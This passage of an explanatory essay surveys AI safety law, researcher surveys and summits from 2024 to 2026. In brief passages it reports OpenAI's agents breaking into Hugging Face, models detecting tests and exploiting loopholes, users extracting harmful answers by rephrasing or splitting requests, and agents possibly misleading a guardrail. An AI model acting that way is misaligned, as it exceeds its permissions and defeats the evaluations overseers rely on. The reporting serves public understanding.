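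### What survived in SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53. It used the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so his objection to regulating by computing power was not decisive. The bigger change was that SB 53 does not ban the release of dangerous models, require audits or create new liability to victims.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version included a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law.

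| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, after the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main target | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with yearly revenue over $500 million | Same as SB 53 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on unreasonably dangerous releases | Yes | No | No |
| Independent audit | Every year | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
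| Whistleblower protection | Broad | Mainly for staff who work on safety risks | None |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| In force | Never | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

SB 53 also forbids developers from misleading the public about catastrophic risks. Each company still writes its own framework, but California can penalise it for breaking that framework, which makes its voluntary promises enforceable.

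SB 53 is close to the first two parts of Anthropic's 2024 proposal, a published plan and a duty of honesty, and it includes the 15-day deadline Anthropic had wanted. It lacks the third part, liability after a catastrophe. Anthropic had warned that with transparency alone, companies could declare "very weak safety and security practices" and face little more than public disapproval. It still endorsed the bill, three weeks before Newsom signed it.

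In August 2025, OpenAI asked California to treat companies as compliant if they followed federal or European rules, and it praised SB 53 after the bill became law. Meta then called the law a positive step. OpenAI and Anthropic also welcomed the New York law while repeating that they wanted a federal one. The debate over federal legislation continued into autumn 2026, when Amodei proposed five principles for such legislation and two members of Congress proposed banning superintelligence.

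Some companies and executives also backed political committees. In August 2025, Meta announced one to support Californian candidates who favoured light regulation of AI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund another, Leading the Future, which later campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Brockman gave his own money, so his donation did not formally represent OpenAI's position.

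Some of the academics who had supported SB 1047, including Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Lessig, also backed a different kind of bill, California's SB 813, under which private organisations approved by the state would certify that developers met safety standards. They praised its ability to adapt as the technology changed, which Anthropic and Newsom had also wanted from regulation.

### The EU's code of practice

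The European Union's AI Act was already law when the debate over SB 1047 ended, but its duties for general-purpose models were broad. The European Commission therefore invited independent experts to write a code of practice defining those duties in detail. Most of the drafting groups' chairs came from universities or research institutes. Bengio led the group on technical measures against the most serious risks, and Matthias Samwald of the Medical University of Vienna led the group on assessing those risks.

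Nearly 1,000 participants could comment on the drafts, and model developers had separate workshops with the chairs. Google and Meta sharply criticised the drafts. The third draft angered civil-society groups by moving large-scale illegal discrimination from the list of risks that every developer must assess to a list of risks to consider. As at Bletchley, the result was less protection against harms from existing products than against catastrophic harms.

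The Commission published the final code in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies to models that could pose "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. That threshold is a tenth of California's. The chapter's main duties are as follows.

- The developer writes a safety framework and decides in advance what level of risk it will accept.
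- It assesses at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.
- It brings in independent evaluators, unless it can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed or cannot find anyone qualified.
- It proceeds with development or release only if the risks are acceptable, and gives the Commission's AI Office a report on the model.
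- It protects the model from theft and reports serious incidents, within two days in the most urgent cases.

The code includes the outside testing and the condition on release that California dropped. Developers still propose their own limits, but the AI Office can challenge them.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI signed the full code. xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright rules an overreach. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta must still show by other means that it complies with the law.

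The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, test models, restrict or withdraw them from the market, and fine a developer up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum is €300 million, far above the penalties in California and New York. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models on sale before August 2025 into compliance.

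### Whether developers support regulation only in general

*Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill* (Lessig, 2024) accused technology companies of claiming to support AI safety while trying to defeat a bill that would require it. OpenAI fit this description best in 2024. Sam Altman had asked Congress for regulation in May 2023, but the company opposed the first American bill that would have imposed serious duties on it and preferred federal bills that would have required little of it.

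Anthropic is the clearest counterexample to the claim that developers oppose every particular law. It negotiated over specific clauses, gave SB 1047 qualified support and endorsed SB 53 while the bill was still pending. It may have been supporting duties that it already met and that would burden less careful rivals more, but it still supported particular bills.

The European signatures are weaker evidence of support than they seem, because the AI Act bound the companies whether they signed or not, and signing made compliance easier to prove. Still, Google and OpenAI accepted a condition on releases in Europe after opposing one in California. They may have objected more to separate rules in each state than to the duty itself, as OpenAI had said, or they may have had no choice in Europe. Meta was consistent in its resistance, opposing SB 1047 and refusing to sign the code.

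Some academics also favoured regulation in general but opposed SB 1047. Li wrote that she was "not anti-AI governance", and Ng told Goldman that some proposals were sensible but SB 1047 was not. Ng wanted a rule against non-consensual deepfake pornography, which would fall mainly on people who misuse AI, while developers came to accept laws that made them publish their safety plans and follow them. Neither of the US laws that the governors signed requires an independent audit or bans the release of a dangerous model.

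## 2024 to 2026: how far researchers disagree among themselves

The academics who argued over SB 1047 were mostly prominent figures, whose views may not be typical. In surveys, many other researchers take the possibility of catastrophe seriously, though few name extinction as their main worry. They are split over whether AI should advance faster or slower, and those at universities are as divided as those at companies.

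### The AI Impacts survey of 2023

AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, for which the project contacted people who had recently published at one of six leading conferences and journals. In October, shortly before the Bletchley Park summit, 2,778 people took part, 15% of those contacted.

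Each respondent received one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. Almost all respondents also estimated the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| What respondents estimated | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
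| Chance that people's inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Chance that future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Chance that high-level machine intelligence turns out "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers.

The medians in the first two rows are inconsistent. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more likely than extinction from AI overall, yet its median is twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, but the same gap appeared in 2022, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

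Wording had an even larger effect on forecasts of when AI would overtake people. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but when asked about automating every occupation, they put the 50% date at 2116. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how researchers asked the question. The survey is therefore good evidence that many AI researchers do not dismiss the danger, but its estimates are a poor guide to how large that danger is.

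In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face complained that the survey's sample left out leading venues for research on AI ethics, and suspected that junior people and those keen to be heard were more likely to reply. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the opposite possibility, that surveys attract researchers who are optimistic about their field.

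AI Impacts' *FAQ* points out that four differently worded questions each produced a median of at least 5%. In the paper's journal version, published in October 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues add that most groups responded at similar rates and that seniority made little difference to estimates of extremely bad outcomes. These findings answer Mitchell's point about junior researchers, but not the one about the missing ethics conferences.

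Grace and colleagues also asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress, including only 5% who chose "much slower", while 27% chose the current speed and 38% chose faster progress. Respondents were to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, so a slowdown would not let a rival pull ahead. Even with that assumption, six months after the pause letter, most did not favour a slowdown. But 70% thought society should prioritise AI safety research more, so many respondents wanted more safety work without slower progress.

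### What the newer surveys add

In *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts summed up the expectations of the researchers it surveyed in 2024 as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". A larger survey from University College London, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), appeared in March 2026, although its respondents had answered in June and July 2024. The team invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of the invitations. Of these respondents, 77% worked at universities or research organisations.

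O'Donovan and colleagues asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" rather than asking for probabilities. Only 3% of the answers concerned existential risk and another 4% concerned alignment and control, so the two categories together made up less than 8%. Malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and the effect on jobs (7%) were each more common than either.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a "normal" technology, not potential superintelligence. The survey answers don't support so strong a conclusion, because the low figure for existential risk shows which risks researchers put first, not which they consider possible. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may still worry more about fraud or propaganda, which are already happening. In the same survey, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable and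 only 24% disagreed.

The survey also found small differences between academic and industry researchers. Those in industry were more likely to think that the public worries too much about AI, and more likely to name hype as their main concern (7% against 4%). 47% of academics and 43% of industry researchers wanted companies to get explicit permission from the creators of texts and images to use them as training data. Two-thirds of all respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' effects.

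*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. In late 2025, 272 experts each estimated the likelihood of harm only for risks within their expertise. For 18 of 24 risks, they gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments took no further measures.

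"Catastrophe" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something less tangible, such as democracy. Financial losses that large could qualify even if nobody died, which helps explain why these numbers are higher than many estimates of extinction risk.

The experts estimated that affordable precautions would lower the chance of a catastrophe caused by dangerous AI capabilities from 21.5% to 12%, and of one caused by competition between developers from 16.6% to 7%. Saeri and colleagues had described the precautions in a single sentence, so the experts may have imagined very different policies. They held AI developers and governments most responsible for reducing the risks, and considered users and the public the most vulnerable.

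Comparing these newer surveys does not show how opinion has changed, because their questions and respondents differ. AI Impacts, however, has repeated many of its questions. Grace and colleagues report that respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey, while the median chance they gave to an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, runs a panel that allows a more recent comparison. The panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction.

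In spring 2026, the panel answered again a question from summer 2025 about how important AI would be by 2040. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the share of experts who thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century", comparable to electricity, rose from 38% to 53%. Most individual forecasts changed only a little. The median expert also put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80% and expected it around 2050 if it came.

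These experts may be too slow to revise their forecasts. They had predicted that the best AI system would reach 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after they answered. The problems change over time, so later scores could be lower. In the spring 2026 round, the median expert expected AI to complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate, by the end of the year. METR had already measured 3.1 hours by 8 May.

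### Tool or agent

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and received 111 responses. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

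| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off AI systems that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

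Academics and industry professionals gave similar answers. Both groups differed much more from safety researchers than from each other, which suggests that a researcher's specialism affects their answers more than their employer does.

Field found two clusters of belief. People in the first group saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that someone could always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe was exaggerated. The second group saw advanced AI as an agent that might develop a drive to preserve itself, and they were more worried. The first group generally wanted AGI sooner than the second did.

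The "tool" group also knew less about safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence, a concept from that research, or knew only the name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would still seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. Among respondents familiar with research on supervising AI systems more capable than humans, 15% thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

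Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments rather than rejection of them. But people who already fear AI are also more likely to read about its dangers, which would produce the same pattern. Familiarity with instrumental convergence also accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the belief that risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Respondents' opinions barely changed after they read a short passage about AI.

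The sample is too small to settle the question. About one in ten respondents was a safety researcher, and most of those were in a Cambridge fellowship programme that Field was also in. Even so, 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought safety work often slows progress and wastes time.

### Which safety research to do first

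Researchers agree more about what to study. In *Expert Survey*, a study for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 specialists to rate 105 areas of research on making AI reliable and secure, and received ratings from 53. Of the respondents who described their jobs, about half were academics, and most of the others worked in industry or at non-profits.

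Respondents scored each area out of five on how much solving its problems would reduce the risk of severe harm (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage), and again on how much progress $10 million could buy in two years. O'Brien and colleagues ranked the areas by multiplying the two average scores.

Forecasting which new abilities appear as models grow ranked first, with 21.25 out of 25, followed by tests of whether models can help with biological and other weapons, tests for deception, and monitoring of AI agents. Opinions also varied least on areas that involved testing, monitoring or detection. The rankings combine the answers of academics and industry researchers, so they show that a mixed group agreed on these priorities, but not whether each profession would have chosen them separately. Some areas had very few raters, and only three people scored the importance of the top-ranked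 area.

Companies' safety frameworks have the same priorities. Researchers disagreed more about how to put protections in place. Controlling access to models, for example, scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for what $10 million could achieve. Developers are better placed to do that work because they have far larger budgets than universities.

### Prohibiting superintelligence until it is safe

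Researchers agree on research priorities but not on what developers should do. The most restrictive of the main academic proposals is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

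Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell signed the statement. So did Steve Wozniak, former US national security adviser Susan Rice and former Trump strategist Steve Bannon. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, also signed, but the heads of the leading developers did not.

The 2023 pause letter had called for a six-month halt to training larger models. The new statement set no time limit and did not cover existing AI products. It asked developers to give up a goal that several of them openly pursue. It did not specify who would judge whether scientists had reached a consensus or how anyone would enforce the ban.

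The most serious difficulty with a prohibition is that it could hold back the companies and countries that obey it while others carry on. Developers faced the same problem when they proposed slowing down in 2026. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a separate proposal, accepts this and concludes that a halt would need all the relevant companies and governments to coordinate. Such coordination would deal with the problem if it worked, but requiring it makes a ban much harder to achieve.

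Critics can also object that nobody can prove a system safe before building it. Russell replied that the statement was not a ban in the usual sense but a demand for adequate safety measures from companies that themselves say their technology might cause human extinction. His reply follows the reasoning behind the safety cases he and Bengio proposed in 2024.

### Bengio's LawZero

Bengio is also trying to build a safer kind of AI. In June 2025 he launched LawZero in Montreal with about $30 million from donors. He made it a non-profit to protect its work from commercial and political pressure, and he wants advanced AI to be a global public good instead of a source of private power.

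Bengio's design, which he calls Scientist AI, would explain the world without acting in it. One part would develop theories to account for what it observes, and another would use those theories to answer questions and estimate how uncertain each answer is. Bengio and his co-authors argued in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that such a system would have no goals and so no reason to deceive people or resist being switched off.

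Scientist AI could also supervise AI agents by estimating, before each action, the probability that the action would cause harm. Software would block the action if that probability was above a set limit. This would require developers to slow the push towards autonomous agents and accept an independent check on the ones they release.

Customers, however, want AI that does things for them. Using Scientist AI as a guardrail partly addresses this, because companies could keep selling agents. But the guardrail must predict an action's consequences at least as well as the agent does, or the agent could mislead it. That probably requires computing power on the scale of the leading companies, and LawZero's initial funding was tiny by comparison. A system that only answers questions can also become an agent if someone connects it to a program that repeatedly prompts it for the next step and carries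 that step out. Design alone can't prevent this, so there must also be rules on who may use the system and how.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which is the kind of action Bengio's guardrail would have to stop. The break-in strengthens the case for supervising agents, but it is not evidence that his design would work.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject the idea that superintelligence is a useful guide to policy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people and institutions kept control of them. Factories took around 40 years to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, especially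 where mistakes are dangerous.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that much of the protection against misuse belongs outside the model. A request for a persuasive email usually looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, but email filters and banks can catch the fraud later. They therefore favour resilience, which means preparing society to limit and recover from harm whatever its source. They want developers to disclose more, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, and ordinary regulators to oversee AI in their own fields. They oppose restricting powerful models to a few companies because this would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on those companies' security.

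A strong argument against Narayanan and Kapoor is that slow adoption by hospitals and factories would not hold back AI companies. A developer can use a new model for its own research the day training ends, so recursive self-improvement could begin long before the rest of the economy adapts. They reply that AI research has bottlenecks too, such as experiments and feedback from real use, and that resilience is worthwhile even if they are wrong about the pace. In November 2025, they and several forecasters who expect rapid change, including Daniel Kokotajlo, published a list of points they agree on. One is that a very strong form of AGI, if it arrived soon, would not be a normal technology.

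Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about how quickly society changes, so better test scores in 2026 do not refute it. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel give them some support, since their most common forecast also is that AI will be about as important as electricity. But on average the same experts gave a 35% chance that AI will be more important than that, comparable to agriculture or even the rise of humans. Policymakers who prepare only for the most common forecast would leave out a large part of what these experts think might happen.

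### LeCun's doubts about language models

Yann LeCun thinks that current methods will not lead to superintelligence. One of his arguments is based on the fact that language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer irreversibly off course, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays correct is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, a 1,000-token answer has a 37% chance of being right, and a 5,000-token answer has less than a 1% chance.

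LeCun also argues that text contains too little information about the physical world. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed systems that learn a model of the world, largely from images and video, and use it to predict the results of their actions before choosing one. Designers would build limits on harmful actions into the systems' objectives. He asks developers to pursue this research and keep it open. As he said during the pause debate, he wants governments to regulate products but not research.

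Many researchers share his doubts about current methods. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Only 27% of Field's respondents thought existing methods could produce it. But developers also train models to reason through problems, use tools and check their own work, rather than relying on scale alone.

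LeCun's formula assumes that no error can be corrected, which is its main weakness. A model can recover from a mistake by running its program, detecting the failure and fixing the fault. By spring 2026, models were completing software tasks that take people hours, at a success rate that would be very unlikely under the formula unless errors were extremely rare. This evidence does less to weaken his argument about the physical world, because a computer can check a program much more easily than a plan for a robot in a kitchen.

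An AI system does not need to be superintelligent to break into a company, even if LeCun is right that language models are limited and that better sandboxes would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. The new kinds of system he wants to build would also need their own tests, because companies have designed their current safety frameworks largely around language models.

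## 2025 to early 2026: the Paris and New Delhi summits

At the first international summit, at Bletchley Park, governments discussed how dangerous the most capable models were. In Paris in February 2025 they mainly discussed investment and AI adoption, and a year later in New Delhi they turned to economic development and access. Researchers and some company heads kept raising the question of danger, often outside the main sessions.

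### Paris: from safety to action

France hosted the summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-host, and named it the AI Action Summit. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, "action" essentially meant adoption. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended, including several dozen heads of state. The French government announced commitments to invest more than €109 billion in AI over the next few years.

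Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the audience, "The biggest risk could be missing out", according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025). Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral AI, wanted Europe and the world to adopt AI faster. OpenAI's executives told Axios that in private meetings, too, government leaders cared more about getting large data centres built in their countries than about safety.

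In the final declaration, 61 countries and regional blocs, including China, supported inclusive and sustainable AI. They agreed to set up a platform for public-interest AI and a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. The United States and Britain refused to sign, for different reasons. A British spokesperson said the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal adequately with national security. The US government reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateral cooperation and its references to diversity and the environment.

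US Vice President JD Vance opened his speech at the Paris summit by saying that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He promised that the Trump administration would keep American AI ahead of the rest of the world, avoid regulation that could kill the industry, keep AI free of ideological bias, and make sure it created jobs (Vance, 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*). He also argued that restricting development would unfairly benefit the companies already in the lead. Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun had a similar worry, that safety laws would hurt small developers and students. The future of AI, Vance said, would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" (Vance, *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*). Days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

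### Three different "missed opportunities"

Dario Amodei called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity" in a statement published by Anthropic. He predicted that AI would resemble "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. He wanted the next summit to focus on keeping democracies ahead in AI, on security risks such as weapons and AI systems acting autonomously, and on economic disruption. He welcomed the safety plans that companies had promised in Seoul, but thought governments should enforce transparency about them and help measure the dangers, including through third-party evaluators. On a podcast afterwards, he predicted that some of the people at the summit would "look like fools" within a year or two (quoted in Reece, 2025).

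Amodei's first two aims conflict, because a country that must stay ahead has a reason to develop AI quickly, even if it also wants time for testing.

Several academics shared his disappointment. Yoshua Bengio wrote that the science showed major risks arising soon enough that leaders should take them much more seriously. Stuart Russell called a leaked draft declaration's failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. The Future of Life Institute had urged countries not to sign.

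Other academics had different complaints. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, told Euronews that the declaration neglected harms people were already suffering and the unequal terms on which smaller countries deal with large technology companies (Davies (2025), *'Devoid of any meaning'*). In *The Paris AI Summit*, written for Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the move away from talk of existential threats but considered the summit a missed opportunity for global governance. *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, a Tech Policy Press commentary, praised the summit for ignoring "far-fetched risks". It called the American and British refusal to sign a missed opportunity, because their signatures would have confirmed the shift away from those risks.

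Amodei's views on catastrophic risk were closer to those of Bengio and Russell than to those of Pichai or Mensch. Bengio and Russell also agreed more with Amodei on this than with some of their fellow academics.

### The International AI Safety Report

The report that governments had commissioned at Bletchley Park was ready in time for the Paris summit. Bengio presented it at a university in Paris four days before the main summit, according to The Standard's *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025). Wildeford notes in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* that it ran to 298 pages. A second edition followed in February 2026.

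More than 30 people, mostly from universities and non-profits, wrote the new edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel. Geoffrey Hinton, Russell and Arvind Narayanan were senior advisers, and Narayanan's co-author Sayash Kapoor joined the writing group. People who disagree about superintelligence therefore worked on the same summary of the evidence, although, according to its disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of any one of them. Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, provided the secretariat.

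Outside specialists review early drafts. The writers then send a combined draft to the advisory panel, the senior advisers, and representatives of companies and civil society. Company reviewers of the 2026 edition included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers consider every group's comments and use them "where appropriate", but they have full discretion over the content, so a company can dispute a finding but cannot veto it.

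That independence does not extend to the evidence, some of which only companies have. For instance, the writers relied on AI companies' own security analyses for signs that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in cyberattacks.

The 2025 edition had concluded that no existing safeguard could reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs. A year later, Bengio and colleagues found that harmful answers had become harder to obtain, but that users could still sometimes get them by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. They recommended "defence-in-depth", or using several safeguards together. If three safeguards each miss one attack in ten, and their failures are unrelated, only one attack in a thousand gets past all three. The real benefit is likely to be smaller, because an attack that gets past one safeguard may also get past the next.

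Meanwhile, testing had become less reliable. Models more often detected tests and exploited loopholes in them, so developers could miss a dangerous ability before release. This weakens the safety frameworks that rely on such tests. Users can also remove safeguards more easily from models that anyone can download.

Bengio and colleagues described an "evidence dilemma" that recurs throughout the debate over commitments. Governments that act early may lock in rules that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Developers had emphasised the danger of acting early when they called the science too young for precise limits, and many academics who supported SB 1047 had emphasised the danger of waiting. Their report does not take sides, which helps explain why so many governments can support it.

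The 2026 edition also covers less. It concentrates on risks from the most capable models and leaves broader concerns such as bias, copyright and environmental harm to other bodies, including a new scientific panel at the United Nations. This moved the report's focus closer to the companies' own safety frameworks and further from the concerns of Timnit Gebru and her colleagues.

### The Singapore Consensus

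Researchers from companies and universities found it easier to agree on what to study. On 26 April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss priorities for safety research. Eight academics, including Bengio, Russell and professors from Tsinghua University in Beijing, had prepared a draft, which they revised several times in response to participants' comments. The resulting paper, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), lists contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and lists Dan Hendrycks under xAI. They took part as individuals and made no commitments on behalf of their employers.

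Song and colleagues grouped the research into three areas.

- Risk assessment covers ways to measure how likely and how severe a harm is. It includes secure facilities where outsiders can test a model without being able to steal it.
- Development covers how to specify what a system should do, build it accordingly, and verify that it does what its designers specified.
- Control covers monitoring a system once it is in use and intervening when something goes wrong.

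Song and colleagues also looked for work that competitors would gain from sharing. Boeing and Airbus sell rival aircraft but exchange safety information, because a crash damages confidence in flying generally. The group thought the same could apply to parts of AI safety, such as verification methods and carefully defined risk thresholds, which companies had so far chosen separately.

The agreement was possible partly because it left out the most disputed question, whether a company should have to use a safety method once researchers had developed it. Song and colleagues excluded policy research and acknowledged that technical solutions were necessary but not sufficient.

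*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which followed a second meeting in May 2026, observed that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, so better methods would not be enough without stronger incentives and ways of holding developers to account. The head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sat on the steering committee, and people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei contributed.

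The new edition made societal resilience a fourth area of research, because misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention alone was failing. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued for resilience a year earlier, for somewhat different reasons. Contributors also wanted ways to check the AI systems that developers now use to supervise other AI systems, since the people in charge may struggle to understand that supervision. A companion document on AI agents sets out ten principles, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it. The document draws on practices at leading developers, though contributors found that methods for groups of interacting agents were still immature.

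### Davos and "The Adolescence of Technology"

In January 2026, a month before the New Delhi summit, Demis Hassabis and Amodei discussed the speed of AI development at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Hassabis said that a somewhat slower pace might be better, so that society could get the transition right, but that this would take international coordination. Amodei also preferred more time, but he thought an agreement to slow down would be very hard to enforce while geopolitical rivals were building the same technology. He wanted the United States to stop selling advanced AI chips to China.

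Later that month Amodei set out his reasoning at length in an essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He divided the dangers of very powerful AI into five groups:

- AI systems that act against people's intentions;
- individuals or small groups that use AI to cause mass destruction, especially with biological weapons;
- governments or companies that use it to seize or keep power;
- large-scale job losses and concentration of wealth;
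- indirect effects of very rapid change, which are hard to foresee.

Amodei included AI companies among those that might abuse their power, since they control large data centres, train the most capable models and influence a great many users. He also explained how competition can weaken a safeguard. The filters that stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons make up close to 5% of the cost of running some of those models. A rival can save that money by leaving such filters out, and the public bears the added risk. Amodei therefore wanted laws to require transparency first, and stricter rules if the evidence of specific dangers grew stronger.

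He rejected stopping or even substantially slowing the technology as untenable. He argued that if one company stopped, others would build the same systems almost as quickly, and if all companies in democracies stopped, authoritarian states would continue. He proposed instead to deny those states advanced chips, which would give democracies a lead, and they could give up part of it to develop AI more carefully.

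For this plan to work, the chip controls must create a lead, and companies must then agree to use it for safety instead of competing with one another. Amodei was confident at Davos that he and Hassabis could reach such an understanding, but neither speaks for the other developers. His argument also implies that Anthropic should keep building, which is in the company's commercial interest. This is a good reason for people outside the industry to examine the argument, although it does not make the argument wrong.

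### New Delhi: what each side said

India called its February 2026 meeting the AI Impact Summit. It was the first in the series held in the Global South, and it lasted five days.

Sam Altman told the main audience that AI urgently needed regulation and safeguards, as other powerful technologies had. He suggested that the world might need a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, to coordinate on AI and respond quickly to changing circumstances. He also warned against letting one company or country control the technology.

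Hassabis said in an interview at the summit that he wanted smart regulation aimed at the real risks, which he identified as misuse and the loss of control over more powerful systems. When the interviewer asked whether he could slow progress down, he replied that his company was only one player among several. Amodei spoke on the main stage about curing diseases and lifting people out of poverty. He then raised concerns about the autonomous behaviour of AI models, misuse by individuals and governments, and job losses.

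Bengio presented the new safety report at a side event. In an interview that week, he said that governments without a trustworthy partner should prepare a "Plan B" so that no country could use AI to dominate the others. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that concern about American and Chinese dominance was widespread among attendees.

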